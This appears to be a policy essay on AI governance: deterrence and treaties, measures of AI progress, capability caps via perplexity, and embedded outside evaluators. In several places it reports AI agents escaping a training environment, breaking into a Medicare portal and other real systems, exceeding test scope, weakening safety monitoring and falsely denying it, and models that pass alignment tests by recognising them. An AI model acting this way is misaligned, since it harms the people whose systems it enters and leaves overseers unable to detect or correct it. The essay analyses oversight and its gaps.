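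If an AI had escaped, bombing a data centre would help only if the AI still depended on it, and some of its copies might be in the attacker's own country. The two governments would have a common enemy, but one might suspect the other of inventing the escape to hide a secret weapon. They might also rely on AI to interpret the evidence, which would be disastrous if their AIs were conspiring, as they do in *AI 2027*.

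*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement among states that anyone who gains an advantage by breaking an AI agreement should lose more than they gained. A superintelligence built by cheating would then know that people wanted its makers penalized. This might influence an AI that broadly shared human values, but a misaligned one would have no reason to punish its makers fairly or to limit the punishment to them.

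### Earlier limits and verified agreements

The idea of using force to limit AI is older than MAIM. Yudkowsky, who in 2008 had dismissed strategies that need everyone to cooperate, called in *Time* in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Because its members could use force, the moratorium would not need everyone to join voluntarily.

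Abecassis would likewise set the limit earlier than Hendrycks and colleagues do, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power. Inspectors can see factories and large data centres more easily than they can judge an AI's abilities. An early limit is also the most robust to a fast takeoff, because it is meant to prevent one from starting. But it would delay some of AI's benefits, and cheaper training methods like DeepSeek's could weaken it.

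*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence. It would allow narrowly targeted air strikes, but only after diplomacy had failed, and any use of force should stop once the threat has gone. Stating this openly is meant to let countries know what to expect and to make the rules harder to misuse. A signed treaty would give an attack more legitimacy than MAIM could, though the countries most likely to break it may not sign.

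*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that a moratorium need not go against a state's self-interest. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a state, sharing the world 60, being dominated 0 and an AI catastrophe −100, and that any race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe. If its rival stops, the state can expect 40 from racing alone and 60 from stopping too. If its rival races, the state can expect −30 from stopping and 5 from racing with an even chance of winning. Each state should therefore stop if it is confident that the other has stopped, and race if it isn't. Verification provides that confidence, so it could matter more than the threat of force.

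Other researchers want to make each side less afraid. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how America could reassure its rivals, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AIs follow. A later government could retrain the AIs, as the general's allies do in Fisher's story, so rivals would want some way to check which rules the AIs follow. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience, and would strengthen the AI industry to deter conflict. This would work against MAIM, which relies on AI projects remaining easy to disable.

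Governments have so far done much less. Shortly before the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure (Gunitsky, *We're all going to die?*, 2026). At the meeting, the two countries set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

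An incident channel could help prevent a mistaken attack, particularly if one side had lost control of an AI and was willing to admit it. But it doesn't define a forbidden step or let anyone inspect a data centre. Britain has since proposed the Manchester Compact, a wider agreement on human control of AI. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. However, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

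## How fast AI is improving, and proposals to cap it in steps

States that want to stop short of a dangerous AI need to know how close they are to one. A regulator who takes six months to act needs to know how much AI will change in that time. Researchers and AI companies published several measurements of the pace of progress in 2026, which give quite different impressions, partly because they measure different things.

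### The length of tasks AI can finish

The best-known figure comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model that finishes nearly all the ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and hardly any of the day-long tasks has a time horizon of one hour.

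The best models were at about that level in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a regulator takes six months to react, task length grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, in the meantime. If a model could do 27-hour tasks when the regulator first noticed it, its successor could do 86-hour tasks, about two weeks of full-time work, by the time the regulator's order took effect.

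An AI that can complete tasks 3.2 times as long is not necessarily 3.2 times as powerful. An AI that can work alone for two weeks might be far more dangerous than one that can manage three days, or hardly more dangerous, depending on the work. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has units of constant size, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same rise in temperature. Without such a scale, he writes, nobody can establish that AI is "improving exponentially" or that its progress is stalling.

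METR's tasks also favour the kind of work AI does best, where a program can check the answer. When METR tried tasks that need judgement, it asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly reports that the measured acceleration is mostly in programming and mathematics. An AI that is brilliant at programming and poor at choosing research questions could still speed up a company's research a great deal, but people would have to choose the questions.

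Rapid progress also makes the tests less useful. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind METR's original figures took people eight hours or less, and that by early 2026 the best models could do nearly all of even an expanded set. METR's trials timing software developers with and without AI also became unreliable, because some developers refused to take part or held back jobs they expected AI to speed up. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how long any one job had taken.

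### How much AI speeds up AI research

A time horizon describes what a model can do in a test, but whether AI is speeding up AI research matters more for a fast takeoff. To find out whether this was happening at Anthropic, METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

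METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score, had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models at about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help.

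*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, but the unreleased ones make that much harder to believe. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool would have looked like this from outside, although Anthropic did give METR inside access. But the public can't check METR's reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

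Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research AI leads. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) reports that the share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, with people still supervising the work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led each piece of work, and they may have given AI too much credit. The share is also a limited guide to speed. If AI did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, the research would take 74% as long, making it only 1.35 times as fast. AI presumably also helps with much of the work that people lead, which would explain how METR could arrive at a larger number.

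In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 23% of the research tasks staff gave them without help in March and 46% in October, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These results depend on which tasks staff hand over, so if staff learn what agents are good at and give them nothing else, the success rate will rise even if the agents don't improve.

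OpenAI's figure is hard to reconcile with METR's. The best public models complete half of METR's 27-hour tasks, yet OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour jobs that researchers gave them. The most likely explanation is that METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite right answer, while a researcher's request often depends on things only the team knows. If that is right, time horizons overstate how close AI is to doing research by itself, and the gap between the two figures could close quickly if companies found a way to give agents the missing background.

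Google DeepMind reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. These accounts could both be true if progress is getting harder and AI's help is keeping it steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have been using the phrase in its looser sense.

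### Will the acceleration feed itself?

None of these measurements settles whether a fast takeoff will happen, because a company can double its pace once and then stay there. The researcher Tom Davidson divides the feedback into three steps in *Updates from METR report* (2026):

1. A more capable AI does more research work.
2. More research work adds to the total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it up.
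3. More research effort produces a more capable AI.

Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he once did, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful work. His view of the other two has changed less. Anthropic doubled its pace without running short of computing power, which counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument, but a shortage might still come later. In the growth equation *dx/dt* = *c*·*x^p*, the three steps together determine whether *p* is above 1. Davidson thinks that "could go either way", although he has become more confident that AI will soon be able to do all AI research.

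He adds that full automation would probably make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback then stopped, and that we couldn't handle that pace. The delay formula supports this. If METR's doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 1.8 or 1.2, task length would grow tenfold or 32-fold, respectively, in the six months a regulator takes to react. An institution could therefore fall badly behind even without an intelligence explosion.

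### Preparing before research speeds up

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that institutions must get ready before AI starts to accelerate technological progress. AI might fit a century of progress into a decade, while parliaments and courts still worked at their usual speed. At ten times the pace, the six and a half years between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic test would have taken about eight months.

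MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not all such problems can wait until very capable AIs can help solve them, because some decisions will come before AI is good enough to help, and some opportunities will have passed by then. A deal to share power, for example, is easier to make while nobody knows who will end up ahead. That suggests companies should agree on limits now, while the leaders are nearly level. A company that was already a year ahead would be much harder to persuade.

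The journalist Kelsey Piper argued in September 2026 that automating research reduces oversight by design. Companies automate so that they don't have to wait for people, but the researchers who used to run experiments might also have noticed that the results looked wrong, or refused to continue. Fisher made much the same point about soldiers and officials. A company could keep its safety team and all its written rules and still lose most of this informal checking.

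Ginns and colleagues try to design oversight for research where it has already been lost. An AI doing research would work in a sealed-off environment and could affect the outside world only through a "gateway", ordinary software that records every action and permits only the kinds that people have approved in advance. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. Actions that are harder to reverse, such as changing the next model's training, would need a written case and a person's signature, as would any decision to create or promote a successor. A monitoring model from the same company would check every action, and a second one from a rival company would check a sample of the routine actions and all of the others.

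Either monitor could freeze the work immediately without human approval, as Brin's AI police would need to be able to do, but only a person on an outside panel could unfreeze it. Stopping work would be the monitors' only power, though a monitor biased towards its own maker could still misuse it by repeatedly freezing a rival's work. The panel would also need enough people to deal with false alarms, or companies would press for weaker monitors.

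Ginns and colleagues tried the design on five hypothetical incidents, and it stopped three before they took effect, a modest result for a design tested only on paper. The two monitors might miss the same problems, and a person who had to approve a new model every few weeks might come to rely on an AI's summary of it. The plan also needs a new government body, and companies would have to let a competitor's AI watch their research, which few would do unless the law required it.

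### Altman and Brockman's proposal

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, propose that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company that reached the agreed limit would have to stop until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough for the next step. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

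This scheme and Plan A's ceiling are attractive because work stops unless someone makes the case for continuing. Inconclusive evidence would count against the company, whereas OpenBrain's committee treats it as a reason to continue in one ending of *AI 2027*. The people judging the evidence would still have to be willing to refuse permission.

A shared limit would also help companies that want to be careful. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its training environment, and Altman and Brockman say the pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. If every company had to stop at the same point, none would fall behind the others by stopping.

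But the proposal lacks most of what it needs to work as a check. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that it doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check that companies comply, or set a penalty for those that don't. The proposal's only guidance on the first limit is that it should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair as the proposal stands, since a movable limit that nobody has yet set doesn't forbid anything. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, went further and suggested an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (*OpenAI Founders Warn AI 'Superintelligence' is Like Nuclear Power*, AI Business, 2023).

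### Perplexity

Altman and Brockman do suggest measuring capability by perplexity. The idea comes from OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whose *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) made the case for it a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. Models learn to do this from a huge amount of text during pretraining, the first stage of building them.

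Suppose a model has to predict two words in a text it has never seen. It gives the correct first word a probability of 1/2 and the correct second word 1/8. The product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the typical probability the model gave to the right answer. Perplexity is one divided by this typical probability, so it is 4. This means the model's predictions were as uncertain, on average, as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

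OpenAI measures its models on code it keeps out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right answer rose from 37% to 40% to 47%. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which on the same assumption is a probability of about 50%.

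Loss is a useful test in one respect, because researchers can forecast it before a training run ends, so a company could stop the run before it crossed a limit. But nobody can forecast well what a model with a given loss will be able to do. When OpenAI published its graph, Yudkowsky remarked that no one on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Anyone setting a limit at 0.70 would therefore be guessing what models past that limit could do. There may be little time to decide, since Pachocki thinks a new burst of advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

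### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but gave three reasons why a limit on loss wouldn't be enough.

His first is that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and teaches it such things as solving problems step by step. This can make a model far more capable with almost no change in loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's capability index:

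| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart in capability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but is well behind o1 and o3 in capability. Mowshowitz makes the same point about a longer period in his blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), where he says OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If companies had agreed in 2023 to stop at a loss slightly below GPT-4's, they could still have made nearly all the progress of those years.

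Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily cheat. For example, a company could raise a model's loss by taking a tenth of the probability the model gives to each possible next word and spreading it evenly over the whole vocabulary. The model would rank the words as before, and engineers could quickly reverse the change. But its loss would rise by about 0.1, enough to make a model that does groundbreaking mathematics look about as capable as GPT-4.5. Companies can also manipulate broader measures of capability, but Kaplan says this is harder.

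The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. He offers some evidence that reinforcement learning makes models less well aligned. In *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees about the danger but thinks Kaplan takes Anthropic's measures of alignment too literally. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 gets its bad aims from this kind of training.

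Even so, a limit on loss might do some good. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. If it also lengthened METR's doubling time from 3.6 to 7.2 months, task length would grow 1.8-fold instead of 3.2-fold in the six months a regulator took to react. That slowdown would be a real gain for institutions, but it falls short of the stopping point that Pachocki wants, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

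Kaplan would rather combine measures of general capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would be harder to cheat, but the effect on research speed is still very hard to measure, even for METR's staff with eleven weeks inside a company.

### Who could check or enforce a limit?

At present, each company would assess its own models. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare how steeply the two loss curves fall but not the losses themselves. Models also divide text into fragments of different sizes, and shorter fragments are usually easier to predict. Ivanov avoided both problems by testing every model on the same recent text, which none of them could have seen in training, and correcting for fragment size. This made a fair comparison possible, but only because the models were public. To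 compare the leading companies' models this way, someone would need access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning.

An inspector would also have to know that the company had handed over its best model. A company that wanted to break the agreement could train another in secret, and only a check on its data centres, like the one in Plan A, would be likely to find it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has proposed that companies release a model publicly before they use it for their own AI research, which would at least stop a leader from building a hidden advantage as UberTool did. Mowshowitz fears that this would give a company in a hurry an incentive to release a model before it was safe.

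A limit also creates disputes about whether a company has crossed it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research less than twice as fast. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the fuller version that METR was allowed to read gave a best estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that July's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company with billions of dollars at stake will tend to round such a number down, so someone else should have the final say on it.

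It is also unclear what would happen to a company that broke the rules. If the agreement is only among companies, the others could punish it mainly by breaking the agreement too. That might deter a company with a small lead, but not one that expected to be unbeatable by the time its rivals found out. Stronger penalties, such as fines or cutting off the supply of chips, need a government. Governments may have to be involved anyway, because competition law limits what rivals can agree to hold back. Altman connects the idea to an accord with the White House, under which AI companies agreed to establish safety standards, but agreeing to establish standards does not give anyone the power to enforce them.

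Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, announced a plan for governments on the same day as Altman and Brockman's proposal. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, so the countries such an agreement needs would take part in the talks.

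Unlike the companies' limit, the planned compact would involve governments, which can pass laws and punish those who break them, but Burnham hasn't proposed a level of capability at which companies must stop. The G20 has no inspectors or courts, and it works by consensus, so one reluctant member could weaken the text. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so at first even Britain might have few ways to enforce them. If negotiations lasted until the end of 2027, they would take about thirteen months. At the current rate METR reports, the length of task that AI can finish would grow about twelvefold in that time.

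Governments could make the two plans work together by writing a limit into law and giving inspectors the right to test unreleased models. Until they do, outsiders can examine those models only if the company agrees.

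## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that it had started giving six METR staff "employee-like" access, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. These arrangements are the closest thing so far to a trial of auditable AI development. They followed a series of incidents in which both companies' agents broke into other people's computers, so we can also ask how much evaluators would have helped.

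Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had promised such access in September. He wanted evaluators to verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes this promise in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers that question with "No". On 12 September, Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI.

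Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. They also miss faults in a company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every use of a model.

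### What evaluators can see and publish

METR's staff at Anthropic have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but can't veto them, as Boero notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and weaker rights to publish.

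Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment of its research speed, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, though METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI gave each of its evaluators a narrower job. The terms below come from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the evaluators' announcements, and excerpts collected in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

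| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on using what staff tell them |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | At first, only that run |
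| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What goes on inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff will examine at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released models. This limit matters most in a fast takeoff. If a company were using a private model to race ahead, an evaluator on these terms could see the danger and be unable to tell the public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

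Conversations with staff are another weak point. Apollo Research can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation goes further. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that evaluators can ask to meet other staff. Such requests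 won't do much for a worried engineer who doesn't want the company to know about the meeting.

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz calls the four evaluators good choices and welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. But he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise, which seems right.

None of these arrangements allows an evaluator to stop a model's training or use. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to the Safety and Security Committee, which has had the authority since 2024 to delay a release. But the committee is part of the foundation that controls OpenAI, and delaying a release doesn't prevent the company from using the model internally. Amodei's comparison with banks fails here because a bank examiner works for a government that can fine the bank, remove its managers or close it, whereas an AI evaluator is there at the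 company's invitation.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. A guide for security specialists, also called *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on three main claims: the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, they probably aren't severely misaligned, and safeguards would probably limit the harm if they were. Anthropic is less sure of the last claim than of the others, and thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had a pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about.

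On 20 October, METR published its review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the company's internal version of the report, before METR had its new access, and call their review "relatively lightweight". Under the older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

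Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have been too reassured, which is a good argument for giving outside evaluators access to unpublished material.

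Limited capabilities are a reason to think a model is safe only until AI improves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it is misaligned, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%. If a later model is certainly capable of causing one, the risk rises to 5%, fifty times as high, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse.

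Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This is the more serious criticism, because it affects how much we can trust any reassuring result. Suppose a well-aligned model passes the tests 95% of the time and a secretly misaligned one passes 80% of the time, perhaps because it can tell when people are testing it. If we initially think there is a 10% chance that the model is misaligned, a pass lowers that only to about 8.6%. To keep working as capabilities grow, a check needs tests that a misaligned model would usually fail, and those become harder to write as models get better at recognising tests.

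More access alone wouldn't solve this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the accounting standards used to check a company's books. Cotra therefore worries that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it, and wants the evidence made public so that researchers can develop proper standards. Redaction conflicts with that goal, even if there are good reasons for each redaction.

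The review also came late, assessing the models of mid-July more than three months afterwards. At the rate METR measures, the length of tasks AI can finish nearly doubles in that time. Anthropic also didn't have to act on METR's criticism and could carry on working. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that another section of Anthropic's previous risk report, on automated research, didn't adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the report for relying on a survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse.

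### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

A check has four steps, and the agent incidents of 2026 went wrong at different ones. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and traced it, but the staff on duty made the wrong decision.

| Incident | Notice | Understand | Decide and act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June | Australia learned of it from OpenAI on 10 September | OpenAI found no evidence that the agent reached patient records | The government couldn't respond for 84 days |
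| A Claude model's break-in, January | Anthropic found it in August | A much wider search found nothing similar or worse | Anthropic notified those affected |
| British test of Claude Mythos 5 | The testers reported it on 4 August | Anthropic published its analysis on 23 October | The testers stopped allowing internet access as standard |

The Medicare case is the clearest failure to tell the people affected promptly. An OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia months later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*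 that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman that he was disappointed by the delay. Hollingworth adds that three other Australian government systems may have been affected.

Australia's reaction time hardly mattered during those twelve weeks, because its officials didn't know there was anything to react to. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra afterwards too. Still, a government that hears first can at least warn other agencies and look for the same weakness elsewhere.

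Agents have also interfered with the monitoring itself. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent incidents in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. ABC News reported the company's view that this might be harmless over-persistence, though OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Weakened monitoring and false denials make problems harder to notice and understand. If a more capable agent did both well, nobody would know enough to decide how to respond.

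Outsiders have quickly found weaknesses in companies' monitoring when allowed to examine it. METR lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March and another at OpenAI, published in October, which a METR employee carried out with one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both uncovered vulnerabilities that the testers describe as novel. It is encouraging that one or two people could find them in three weeks, but this also suggests that a capable AI might find them too.

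Outside review can expose problems even when the reviewers find nothing themselves, because preparing material for them can make a company look at its records again. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases in July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, a break-in from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with the outside evaluator METR.

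The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. METR's six staff would need almost 670 years to read them all, if each read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year. Even the 9.2 million that an automatic scan picked out would take them nearly 13 years. Anthropic used Claude to review those, which was probably the only practical way. But if Claude tends to overlook some kinds of misbehaviour by other Claude models, the review could miss them, which is Rost's worry about checks that share a weakness. Evaluators could reduce this risk by searching with another company's AIs and reading a random sample themselves.

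Evaluators can also cause incidents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident and changed its practice. Evaluators can also be attacked. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents of its own, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes no sensitive information was accessed. Giving evaluators more access increases the damage such a theft could do.

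A safeguard can fail without any agent misbehaving, even if it passed its original tests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* mentions an example in its section on chemical and biological weapons. The company's classifiers, which automatically screen for dangerous requests, had a gap that Anthropic didn't notice for eleven months.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over the leading companies. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market.

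OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a code of practice that fills in some of the details. It sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for a first incident report, depending on the kind of harm. It also calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions such as when a company can't find a suitable evaluator. Signing the code was voluntary, but the Act's duties are mandatory. The main gap is that a model a company builds and uses only for its own research may escape those duties, which apply to models that companies put on the European market.

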